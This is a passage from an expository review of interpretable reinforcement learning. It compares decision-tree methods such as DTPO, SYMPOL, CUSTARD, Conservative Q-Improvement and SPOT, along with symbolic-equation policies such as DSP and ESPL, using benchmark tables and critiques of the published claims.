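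| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Three-dimensional grid | 0.00 | 49.3 | 0.00 | 53.2 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

DTPO had the higher average on 7 tasks and VIPER on 10. VIPER tended to do better where the DQN had learned well, and DTPO where PPO had, so the comparison partly measures the difference between two ways of training a network. On the three-dimensional grid, the DQN earned no reward, which left VIPER with nothing useful to copy. With only three training runs per task, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

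DTPO took 0.6 to 2.2 hours per task on one processor core, while VIPER took 3.9 to 8 hours. Most of VIPER's time went into training the DQN, and Vos and Verwer say that a better-integrated implementation would be considerably faster. Both methods used roughly 15 million environment steps, which for VIPER consisted of 10 million to train the DQN and 4.7 million for VIPER itself.

Some of the resulting policies were very short. A separate test of tree sizes kept the best of six runs and found that four leaves were enough for near-perfect play on cart pole. That tree essentially moves the cart towards the side the pole is leaning to. When the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up first, near-optimal trees needed 64 leaves or more. Vos and Verwer say that even their smaller tree for this task may be too large to understand completely. Parts of it are still readable, such as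 two nearly mirror-image branches for when the cart has strayed too far left or right.

The main drawback of DTPO is that it builds each tree from scratch, so anything the previous tree had learned is lost unless the latest batch also contains it. A neural network retains earlier learning in its weights. Batches of 10,000 steps were enough for most of these tasks, and harder ones could benefit from 50,000. All 17 tasks had a finite set of actions.

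### SYMPOL: hard tests during training

The loss from hardening disappears if the tests are hard from the start. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with SYMPOL, short for "symbolic tree-based on-policy RL". SYMPOL uses the straight-through estimator, which rounds each gradual test to 0 or 1 when the tree chooses an action, but ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the gradual version when the learner calculates the gradient.

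For example, if a quantity is 0.3 above its threshold, the gradual test gives 0.574, which SYMPOL rounds to 1. The state goes entirely down one branch, but the threshold still receives a gradient proportional to 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.245. SYMPOL chooses which quantity to test in a similar way. Each test has a score for every quantity and uses only the highest-scoring one, but the gradient can still raise the scores of the others.

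The gradient is no longer exact, and a hard tree can change its behaviour suddenly. If the top test switches to a different quantity, states may end up in different parts of the tree. Marton and colleagues therefore added several measures to stabilise training. SYMPOL collects few steps between updates at first, then repeatedly doubles the number until it is 128 times larger, and the batch size grows at the same rate. A penalty also keeps the scores and leaf values from becoming so large that they are hard to change.

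Without the growing batches, SYMPOL's average score over five control tasks fell from 0.99 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best version's result. Without the growing number of steps, it fell to 0.60. The largest drop, to 0.08, came from using the same architecture for the policy and the "critic", the part that estimates how good each state is. SYMPOL's critic is normally an ordinary neural network, as is DTPO's. Neither method copies an oracle, but both train a network and discard it when the tree is finished.

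The table compares SYMPOL with other policies on these tasks. The hardened trees follow the method of Silva and colleagues with some improvements, and the copied trees have up to eight levels. Nodes include both tests and leaves.

| Policy | Cart pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Gradual tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 | n/a |
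| Same tree, hardened | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Tree copied from a network | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | n/a |

Hardening reduced performance on cart pole far more here than in Silva and colleagues' own experiment, where it had almost no effect, possibly because Marton and colleagues chose the size and settings that best suited the gradual tree. The resulting tree had seven levels, much larger than cart pole requires, and every additional test can go wrong when it is hardened.

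SYMPOL's trees also started with seven levels, which allowed up to 255 nodes. Marton and colleagues removed tests whose answer was already certain, leaving between 23 nodes on mountain car and 79 on acrobot. The mountain-car tree mostly accelerates in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up enough speed to climb the hill.

A million training steps took about 29 seconds on one graphics card, against 24 seconds for a neural network. Lunar lander took nearly seven minutes because its simulator was slower. These times exclude the 60 trials per task that Marton and colleagues ran to find good settings. If each trial took as long as a final run, the search added about half an hour for each of the faster tasks and almost seven hours for lunar lander.

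SYMPOL did especially well in grid puzzles, where inputs such as "lava in front" suit yes-or-no tests. In a puzzle with a gap in a lava field, it scored 0.95 out of 1, while the network scored 0.76. In another puzzle, reading the tree revealed a fault that was not visible in the score. The agent had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall to the goal, but it had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included a check for the goal, which the agent then reached.

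### Other ways to reduce the loss

A related method, ICCT (interpretable continuous control trees), also trains hard tests with the straight-through trick. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) uses it because trees hardened only after training tend to lose important features from their tests. Vos and Verwer object that ICCT needs linear formulas in its leaves to keep its trees small, and that these formulas make the trees harder to read.

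*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) takes a milder approach, adding a penalty during training that pushes each test to rely mainly on a few quantities. The tree trained by PPO is used unchanged as the policy, but its tests are still gradual, and people still choose the depth of a complete tree in advance.

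### The lunar lander problem

Lunar lander remains difficult for trees trained on reward. SYMPOL scored −57 and the hardened tree of Silva and colleagues scored −88, while Marton and colleagues' network scored 241. Vos and Verwer did not test DTPO on this task.

But trees can represent a good landing policy. Ringer and Tokic copied a PPO network into a tree with at most 1,024 leaves, and the tree scored 233, above the network's 149. Such a tree is far too large to read. SYMPOL's trees were limited to 128 leaves, which may explain part of the gap. Finding a good tree from reward alone may also be harder than copying a network into one, and SYMPOL's million training steps may have been too few.

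## Trees grown by reinforcement learning: iterative bounding

DTPO and SYMPOL train trees on reward, but a person has to limit the size of the tree beforehand. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent determine the size. At each step, the agent can either act or test whether a quantity lies below a threshold, and each test normally carries a small reward penalty. The tests it makes before acting form a path through a decision tree, so the tree grows wherever another test increases later reward by enough to outweigh the penalty. The training method is called CUSTARD, short for "Constrain Underlying Solution to a Tree; Apply RL to Domain".

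### Acting or asking

Topin and colleagues wrap the original task in a larger one, the iterative bounding Markov decision process. Its state contains the n quantities of the original state, plus a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each:

(s₁, …, sₙ, L₁, U₁, …, Lₙ, Uₙ)

The bounds record what the agent has found out since its last ordinary action. If the agent asks whether sᵢ ≤ v and the answer is yes, Uᵢ drops to v. If the answer is no, Lᵢ rises to v. The original state doesn't change while the agent asks. The agent receives a fixed reward ζ for each question, which Topin and colleagues usually set to a small penalty such as −0.01. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the environment responds as usual and all the bounds return to their widest values.

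To keep the number of questions finite, a person chooses how many thresholds the agent can try per quantity. With three thresholds and an interval from 0 to 2, the agent can ask about 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If it learns that the value is at most 1, the next three thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cart pole has four quantities, so the agent has 12 possible questions at any time.

A person also has to set the widest bounds. Two of the four cart-pole quantities are speeds with no natural limit, and Topin and colleagues restricted them to ±2 and ±1.4. When they set the bounds to ±10 for all four, the trees became deeper.

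The following procedure turns a finished policy into a tree.

1. Start with the widest bounds and look up what the policy does.
2. If it takes an ordinary action, create a leaf with that action.
3. If it asks a question, create a test. Repeat the procedure with the bounds that follow from "yes", then with those that follow from "no".

Converting the policy to a tree preserves its behavior exactly, unlike copying a network with VIPER or turning gradual tests into hard ones. The procedure works only if the policy's choices depend on the bounds alone, so CUSTARD hides the original state from the policy. If the policy could see that state, it could choose actions without asking penalized questions about it.

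### A grid of four cells

Kohler and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with a 2×2 grid. The coordinates x and y run from 0 to 2, and the goal is the lower right cell. The agent starts in a random cell. Any action at the goal earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent there, while actions in other cells earn 0. A tree with only one test can reach the goal by the shortest route from any cell. It moves the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise.

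The table follows this policy from the upper left cell. The agent sees only the bounds.

| Step | Hidden cell | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" | ζ |
| 2 | Upper left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Move right | 0 |
| 3 | Upper right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" | ζ |
| 4 | Upper right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Move down | 0 |
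| 5 | Goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" | ζ |
| 6 | Goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Move down | 1 |

The last two steps then repeat forever. Averaged over the four starting cells, the value of this policy is

V = (4ζ + γ + 2γ³ + γ⁵) / (4(1 − γ²))

With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.5, this comes to 73.9. Always moving right is worth 49.75, because it reaches the goal from only one of the other three cells, and asking questions forever is worth 50. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the one-test tree is the best deterministic policy when ζ is between 0 and 1. If ζ is lower, it is better never to ask a question, and if ζ is higher, it is better never to act. The forerunner of their paper, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023), therefore requires ζ to be below the highest ordinary reward, but warns that learning algorithms can still end up asking questions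 forever.

The agent has to be rewarded for its questions in the 2026 version, whereas Topin and colleagues penalized them, because the two versions discount questions differently. In the 2026 version, a question takes up a time step like any other action, so it delays all later rewards, and an agent at the goal that asks before every move collects the reward of 1 only half as often. Topin and colleagues use a separate discount factor after questions, which they set to 1 in most of their experiments. Under that rule, and with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the one-test tree would be worth 98.0, while always moving right would still be worth 49.75. The 2026 grid experiments thus test a somewhat different problem from the original one, with a much smaller advantage for the correct tree.

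### Training with a second set of values

Hiding the state from the policy causes trouble for standard Q-learning, which judges an action partly by the value of the next observation. The bounds return to their widest values after every ordinary action, so the next observation is the same whether the agent moves into the goal or away from it.

CUSTARD solves this by learning two Q-functions. Let o be the bounds and s the hidden original state. The policy uses Q(o, a), while U(s, o, a) also sees the hidden state and serves only for training. After an action with reward r that leads to s′ and o′, both functions move towards the target

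r + γ U(s′, o′, a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest Q(o′, a). The policy picks the next action from the bounds alone, but U estimates that action's value in the actual state. U is discarded after training, like the critics in DTPO and SYMPOL.

Topin and colleagues compared CUSTARD with VIPER in 50 trials on each of three tasks. In cart pole, they limited the trees to two levels and episodes to 200 steps. PrereqWorld is a production task in which the agent has to make some items before it can make others. In PotholeWorld, the agent drives along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10 per cent less reward than the other two, which have potholes that each reduce the reward by 5 points.

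| Method | Cart pole, reward | PrereqWorld, depth | PotholeWorld, reward | PotholeWorld, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, copying a DQN | 200.0 | 5.7 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 198.7 | 4.3 | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.3 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| CUSTARD with nearest neighbours | 200.0 | 3.9 | 49.2 | 9.7 |

The nearest-neighbour version estimates Q-values from similar past situations instead of using a neural network. All the methods came close to the best possible reward in PrereqWorld, and CUSTARD did so with shallower trees. In the road environment, staying in the first lane all the way earns a reward of about 45, so the PPO version had learned little more than that. The nearest-neighbour version came close to the maximum of 50.

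CUSTARD's advantage over VIPER was clearer when Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the PotholeWorld trees. As on the frozen lake, VIPER's trees earned a low reward because the oracle they were trained to copy was too complicated for a small tree. When CUSTARD's tree was too small to avoid the potholes in the other lanes, it took the first lane.

CUSTARD's smaller trees required more training experience than VIPER's. VIPER's oracle trained for 100,000 steps on cart pole and on PrereqWorld. CUSTARD's DQN version trained for a million episodes, according to the paper's appendix, and its PPO version trained for up to 3.2 million steps.

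### Acting on partial information without a memory

Kohler and colleagues showed that the problem CUSTARD addresses is a partially observable Markov decision process, a type that researchers already knew to be hard. Such a process has the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, but the agent cannot see the state. It receives an observation instead, and a function Ω gives the probability of each observation in each state. In iterative bounding, the hidden state is the pair (s, o) and the agent always observes o.

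An agent in such a problem normally does best by remembering what it has seen. In the grid, an agent that had just moved right from the left-hand side would know it was now on the right and would not need to ask again. But a decision tree starts from the top at every step, so the policy must be memoryless, choosing its action from the current observation alone. It must also be deterministic, because a tree has one action per leaf.

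Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, even if all the transition probabilities and rewards are known, so no known algorithm can quickly solve every large instance. There are |A|^|O| deterministic memoryless policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. Even the four-cell grid has six actions (four moves and two questions) and nine observations (the possible sets of bounds), which gives 6⁹, or about ten million, policies.

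A hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular tree is hard to find. The grid illustrates two obstacles that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan described in 1994.

One is that the best memoryless policy may be random. An agent that moves right or down with equal probability always reaches the goal eventually, without making any tests. With γ = 0.99, this policy is worth 98.5, far more than the one-test tree's 73.9. Algorithms that adjust action probabilities therefore tend towards a policy that no ordinary tree can represent.

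The other is that no deterministic policy is best from every cell. For an agent in the upper right cell, always moving down is worth 99, while the one-test tree is worth only 73.9 because it keeps repeating its test. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best in all states, and Q-learning relies on this to improve its estimates one at a time. Here the value of an observation is an average over the hidden states that share it, and that average shifts whenever the policy changes. An update that improves the estimate for one observation can therefore make the estimates for others wrong.

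### The 2026 benchmark

CUSTARD can learn from samples like any other reinforcement learning method. To answer a question, the program only compares the current value of a quantity with a threshold, which doesn't require knowing how the environment will respond to an action. But Vos and Verwer, in their paper on DTPO, and Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies* (2025), both wrote that the method needs full knowledge of the iterative bounding process. Kohler and colleagues say this misunderstanding is partly why CUSTARD rarely appeared in comparisons before 2026.

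Kohler and colleagues ran their own tests on the four-cell grid, because they could calculate the best tree for every value of ζ. They tried three standard algorithms: Q-learning, Sarsa (a variant that learns from the action the agent actually takes next) and policy gradient. They also tried an "asymmetric" version of each, which has access to the hidden state only during training. CUSTARD's pair of Q-functions is an early example of this approach. All six algorithms stored their values in tables, so the results don't depend on how well a neural network trains.

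In the main experiment, each algorithm trained 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. None of them found the one-test tree at a high rate. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats one move forever. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree in almost all of its 100 runs. Asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa found the right tree more often than the ordinary versions. When ζ was outside the range from 0 to 1, the best policy was never to ask or never to act, and the algorithms learned it consistently.

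Kohler and colleagues then fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the algorithms' settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. They compared three tasks: the plain grid, the iterative bounding version with the state visible, and the same version with the state hidden. Across all settings, Q-learning found the best policy in about 50 per cent of runs on the first two tasks and in 3 per cent on the third.

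These percentages include many poor settings. With the best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa both found the one-test tree in all ten runs, and policy gradient found it in four of ten. But somebody has to find those settings first. For asymmetric Sarsa, this meant trying 768 combinations, or 7,680 runs and up to 7.7 billion steps, to learn one test on a grid of four cells.

As a control, Kohler and colleagues used a task in which hiding the state does no harm. The agent receives one of four points, may ask about its coordinates, and then must label it green or red. The next point is random whatever the agent answers, so all the points inside the bounds are equally likely, and the bounds contain all the information the agent could use. On this task, ordinary Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradient consistently found the best tree.

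Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observability is most likely the main obstacle. The evidence supports this, though neither comparison fully isolates the cause. In the labelling task, the agent's choices also have no effect on what happens later, which removes most of the difficulty of reinforcement learning. In the grid with a visible state, the best policy never asks a question, so the agent doesn't have to learn to use the answers.

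### Cart pole again

The same paper reports an attempt to reproduce CUSTARD's results on cart pole, again with trees of at most two levels and a maximum score of 200. Topin and colleagues had not described some settings, such as how they enforced the depth limit, so Kohler and colleagues tried 12 versions of the task and trained each combination of settings 20 times. For comparison, they used VIPER and DAgger to copy ordinary networks.

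| Method | Average with the best settings | Best tree | Most frequent or typical tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTARD with PPO | 139 | 175 | 12 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 53 | 160 | 9.5 |
| Copying a network | n/a | 200 | 185 |

Direct training sometimes found a good tree, but it most often produced trees that repeated one action or one question forever. The copied trees were nearly the same from run to run and mostly tested how fast the pole was turning.

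These results are far below the scores of 199 that Topin and colleagues reported for the same two versions of CUSTARD. For DQN, less training may explain part of the gap. Kohler and colleagues trained it for a million time steps, but the original appendix gives a million episodes, and a cart-pole episode can last 200 steps. Training can't explain the result for PPO, which had slightly more of it than in the original. With the original penalty of 0.01 per question, PPO's best average was only 119. Questions were not discounted in this experiment either, so the grid's setup can't be the only cause of the method's difficulties.

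Copying an oracle also has a weakness, which the four-cell grid shows. All actions at the goal are equally good, so an oracle may choose "left" there. It then uses three different actions across the grid, but a tree with one test has only two leaves and cannot reproduce all three. VIPER and DAgger often failed to find the best one-test tree when the oracle broke ties by taking the first action in a fixed order. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found it, using an oracle trained for only 10,000 steps.

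Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on imitation or on trees with a structure fixed in advance. They also point out that iterative bounding requires a person to choose which questions to offer and what value of ζ will produce a tree of the desired size.

### Splitting a leaf only when it pays

A tree can also grow during training without any question actions. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf and replaces a leaf with a test and two new leaves whenever the expected improvement is large enough. It uses no neural network. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

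Each leaf also keeps a list of possible tests. For every test, it stores what the Q-values would be on either side and how often the agent would land there. If V is the share of time the agent spends in the leaf, v_L and v_R are the shares that would go left and right, and Q(a) is the current value of the leaf's action, the estimated gain from a split is

V × [v_L (max Q_L − Q(a)) + v_R (max Q_R − Q(a))]

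Suppose a robot always moves forward in some leaf, and moving forward there is worth 4 on average. A quarter of the time the robot is close to an obstacle, where moving forward is worth 1 and turning is worth 3. The rest of the time, moving forward is worth 5. Splitting the leaf by distance to the obstacle would gain 0.25 × (3 − 4) + 0.75 × (5 − 4) = 0.5, multiplied by V. If turning were worth only 1 near the obstacle, the gain would be 0.25 × (1 − 4) + 0.75 × (5 − 4) = 0. The values on the two sides would still be very different, but the robot would move forward on both, so the split would make the tree larger without improving it.

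Two earlier methods that grew trees by reinforcement learning, UTree from the 1990s and one that Larry Pyeatt published in 2003, split a leaf if this made the estimated values more accurate, even if the split did not change the agent's behaviour.

The gain required for a split starts high, falls slightly after every step without one, and returns to its starting level after a split. The most valuable tests therefore tend to come first, and the Q-values have time to settle between splits. The method never removes a test, so a poor early choice stays in the tree.

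Roth and colleagues evaluated the method on RobotNav, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each result is an average over ten trials of 500,000 steps.

| Method | Nodes | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.7 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, settings for reward | 20.2 | −18.6 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, settings for size | 7.0 | −27.2 |

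The seven-node trees did almost as well as the larger ones in nine of the ten trials and failed in the other. When Roth and colleagues forced Pyeatt's method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its reward fell to −102.6.

These trees are very small and took only a modest amount of training, but finding good settings took much more. The search covered 960 combinations of settings, or 480 million training steps if each ran once at full length. RobotNav is the only task with published results, and Roth and colleagues did not compare their method with a neural network or with VIPER.

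UTree, in the 1990s, and Conservative Q-Improvement, which Topin helped develop in 2019, both trained tree policies without first computing an expert policy. Kohler and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they write in the 2026 paper that Topin and colleagues' 2021 work proposed the first reinforcement learning algorithms to do so. They also describe the 2021 work as the only one they know of that trains trees of no fixed shape to balance reward against interpretability. This claim is easier to defend, because Conservative Q-Improvement limits the size of a tree through its splitting threshold but does not include a penalty for size in the reward it maximises. Roth and colleagues suggested such a penalty as future work.

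### The best tree for a known model

OMDT, the method of Vos and Verwer that needs to know every transition probability, finds its trees by combining two sets of equations.

One set describes the task. Let φ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises the total reward

Σₛ Σₐ φ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to a balance condition for every state:

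Σₐ φ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′ Σₐ P(s | s′, a) φ(s′, a)

The left side is the number of visits to s, and the right side is the sum of the episodes that start there, with probability p₀(s), and the arrivals from other states. Without further conditions, an ordinary solver can easily find the best policy.

The other set describes the tree. Each test uses one threshold on one feature, each leaf has one action, and φ(s, a) must be 0 unless s reaches a leaf whose action is a. These conditions involve yes-or-no choices, which make the problem much harder, and the number of choices grows with the number of states.

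In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) put OMDT's practical limit at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees of five to seven levels. They note that OMDT needed hours to overtake VIPER in tic-tac-toe. Their method breaks the problem into smaller ones.

1. Start with a random policy and calculate the value of every state under it.
2. For each state and action, calculate Q(s, a), the return from taking that action once and then following the current policy.
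3. Find the tree whose actions have the highest total Q-value over all states.
4. Make this tree the current policy and return to step 2. At the end, keep the best tree found.

For step 3, SPOT uses branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of trees at a time, such as all trees whose top test has a threshold below 0.5. The program calculates an upper limit on the scores in a group by using, for each state, whichever tree in the group does best for that state. If this limit is lower than the score of a tree already found, the program discards the group. Otherwise, it divides the group in two and continues. The calculation is separate for each state, so many processors can share it.

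Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on nine tasks, using trees of three levels and allowing 60 minutes per task. They also ran a version of SPOT that started from a tree OMDT had found in five minutes. The table gives normalised returns (higher is better) for six of the tasks.

| Task | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, starting from OMDT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administration, second version | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
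| Tiger chasing an antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| Firewire protocol | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network, second version | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Shared network channel, larger version | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |

SPOT alone beat OMDT on five of the nine tasks and lost on four. Starting from OMDT's tree helped a lot on the Firewire task but hurt on the tiger task. Xiong and colleagues describe their method as an order of magnitude faster, but this comparison gives every method the same hour, so it measures the quality of the trees rather than the time needed to find them. Some of the reported percentage gains also mean little; a gain of 506 per cent on a smaller version of the shared-channel task was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

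SPOT's guarantee of optimality is also limited. Xiong and colleagues prove that it reaches the best policy if a tree of the allowed size can represent that policy, which small trees often can't. In the experiments, each round lasted at most five minutes and left about half of the tree's parameters fixed. Xiong and colleagues also weighted all states equally in step 3, although their theory weights states by how often the agent visits them. A tree could therefore score well by choosing good actions in states that the agent rarely reaches.

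One type of task needs no such search. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions always has an optimal tree of depth on the order of log k + 2ᵈ, provided the tree's tests can use weighted sums of the coordinates. They also show how to construct it.

Extending the sides of every obstacle into lines divides a two-dimensional maze into rectangles. An optimal route can always run from one crossing of these lines to the next. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then picks the corner that gives the shortest total distance to the goal. With 100 obstacles, the maze has up to 201 lines in each direction, so finding the rectangle takes about 16 tests. But the maze can have about 40,000 rectangles, each with its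 own branch, so the whole tree would be too long to read.

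## Control policies written as equations

A tree that tests one quantity at a time needs a staircase of branches to approximate a slanted border, whereas an equation can describe the same border with a single weighted sum. Equations also suit tasks where the action is a number, such as a force or a steering angle, because their output can vary smoothly. A tree with 16 leaves and one value per leaf can produce only 16 different actions. Good equations are hard to find because the number of possible equations grows very quickly with their length, and replacing one operator can make a good policy useless.

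### A neural network that writes equations

Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced Deep Symbolic Policy (DSP), in which a neural network proposes equations and only the best equation survives. For cart pole, DSP found

force = 10.03 × lean + 0.45 × spin

Here lean is the pole's angle and spin is how fast that angle changes. Writing each operator before its inputs turns the equation into a list of seven tokens: +, ×, 10.03, lean, ×, 0.45, spin. The list needs no brackets because each operator takes a known number of inputs. DSP produces lists like this one.

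1. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Draw one at random and repeat until the equation is complete.
2. Write a batch of N equations this way. Let each one control the agent and record its average return R.
3. Find the return R_ε that only the best fraction ε of the batch reaches.
4. Adjust the network so that it becomes more likely to write the equations above this level, and return to step 1.
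5. When the search ends, tune the constants in the best equations, for example by Bayesian optimisation.

Step 4 changes the network's weights in the direction

(1/εN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R_ε) ∇ log p(τᵢ)

The sum covers the equations whose return is at least R_ε, and p(τᵢ) is the probability that the network generates equation τᵢ. With a batch of 1,000 and ε = 0.05, only the best 50 equations affect the update. Ordinary reinforcement learning would try to raise the average return of all 1,000, but the user needs only one good equation. Because such a search can settle too early on one kind of equation, Landajuela and colleagues also reward variety and adjust the network's initial probabilities. *Deep Symbolic Optimization* (Hayes, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a general framework for discovering equations that the same group later built on this idea.

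In the cart-pole equation, if the pole leans right by 0.05 and is swinging back at a speed of 0.2, the force is 0.50 − 0.09 = 0.41, so the cart moves right. The two terms are the proportional (P) and derivative (D) terms of a PID controller, the form that Verma and colleagues wrote into the sketch for NDPS. DSP found them without a sketch, though on a much easier task than driving. The equation leaves out the cart's position and speed, so nothing in it stops the cart from drifting towards the end of the track.

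### One action at a time

A walking robot with four motorised joints needs four equations, one for each joint. If all four start out random, the robot falls over whatever any one of them does, so it is hard to tell from the returns which equation was at fault. DSP therefore relies on a trained neural network, called the anchor, for tasks with several actions.

1. Train an ordinary network to control all four joints.
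2. Search for an equation for the first joint while the network controls the other three.
3. Keep the best equation and search for one for the second joint, with the network controlling the remaining two.
4. Continue until equations control every joint, then discard the network.

DSP is only partly distillation, because it scores an equation by the return it achieves, so the equation may differ from the anchor if that works better. But the first equations have to fit the anchor's behavior, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* that this may limit the final performance.

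The comparison in the paper that introduced ESPL covers eight tasks. The table shows average returns over 1,000 episodes for DSP, ESPL and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for training neural networks. The "fitted equation" is produced purely by imitation, by searching for the equation that best matches the recorded actions of a trained network.

| Task | Actions | SAC network | Fitted equation | DSP | ESPL |
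|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 1 | 1,000 | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 |
| Pendulum | 1 | −155 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 |
| Double pendulum | 1 | 9,360 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum on a cart, swing-up | 1 | 891 | −19 | 892 | 890 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 277 | 56 | 261 | 284 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 | 2,613 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 |
| Bipedal walker | 4 | 308 | −111 | 312 | 309 |

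The fitted equations failed on every task except mountain car. They had the usual weakness of behavioural cloning, and a short equation cannot match a network's actions in every state. DSP's equations are just as short, but DSP found them by searching for high return, and they did about as well as the network on most tasks. The largest gap was on Hopper, where DSP earned 19 per cent less than the network.

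Landajuela and colleagues reported that DSP had a better average rank than seven neural methods. In Guo and colleagues' later comparison, three of those seven ranked ahead of DSP. Guo and colleagues kept the best of three runs for each neural method, which may have improved those methods' results. DSP had the best of three runs for each action, so the equations for the walker's four actions were chosen from twelve runs.

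By Guo and colleagues' count, DSP's search took 2 million episodes on each task with one action and 400,000 on each of the others. Scoring an equation takes at least one episode, so DSP could have tried up to 2 million equations per task. A cart-pole episode can last 1,000 steps, so the search on that task could have taken up to 2 billion steps. The episode count excludes episodes spent tuning constants, and the tasks with several actions also required a trained anchor.

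### ESPL: learning the equation by gradient

ESPL (Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning) starts with one huge equation that contains many smaller ones and removes parts of it during training. It has no separate network that proposes equations.

The huge equation has the layout of a neural network. Each layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs and feeds them to multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm operators. Later layers receive the original state as well as the results of all earlier layers, so a sine in the last layer can still apply directly to the angle of a pole, for example. A final weighted sum gives the action, and each action has its own structure of this kind.

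To shorten the equation, ESPL gives every weight a probability p of staying in it. At each training step, the learner draws at random which weights to keep and sets the others to zero. The straight-through trick that SYMPOL uses for its tests supplies a gradient for p. The learner then minimises

L = L_SAC + α₁L_penalty + α₂ max(Σp − l_min, 0)

L_SAC is the ordinary training objective of soft actor-critic, which favours actions with high estimated returns. The middle term penalises inputs that cause numerical problems in the operators, such as a divisor close to zero. The last term is a penalty that applies when the expected number of weights exceeds a limit, l_min, which falls during training from the full number to a small target. α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

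By the end of training, almost every p is close to 0 or 1. On every task, the average distance of p from 0.5 was at least 0.4995, out of a possible 0.5. Fixing the equation therefore changes very little, whereas hardening a gradual tree can ruin it. ESPL needs no oracle, but it trains two neural networks as critics and a small one that controls how much the agent explores. It discards all three after training.

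The next table compares how much experience the two methods used and how long their equations are. Length is the number of operators, constant terms and variable terms, averaged over the actions. A variable and its coefficient count as one term.

| Task | DSP, episodes | ESPL, episodes | Ratio | DSP, length | ESPL, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 2,000,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 3 | 3 |
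| Double pendulum | 2,000,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 1 | 15 |
| Lunar lander | 400,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Hopper | 400,000 | 3,000 | 133 | 12 | 24.6 |
| Bipedal walker | 400,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 12.5 | 17 |

Guo and colleagues' claim that ESPL needs "thousands of times fewer" interactions than DSP holds only for the tasks with one action. On the three harder tasks, ESPL needed 133 to 400 times fewer, before counting the anchor. The paper's episode counts may also be too low. The training curves for the easy tasks run to 500,000 steps, or 1,000 steps for each of the 500 episodes, but a standard pendulum episode ends after 200 steps. At that length, ESPL would have used 2,500 episodes on the pendulum task, still 800 times fewer than DSP.

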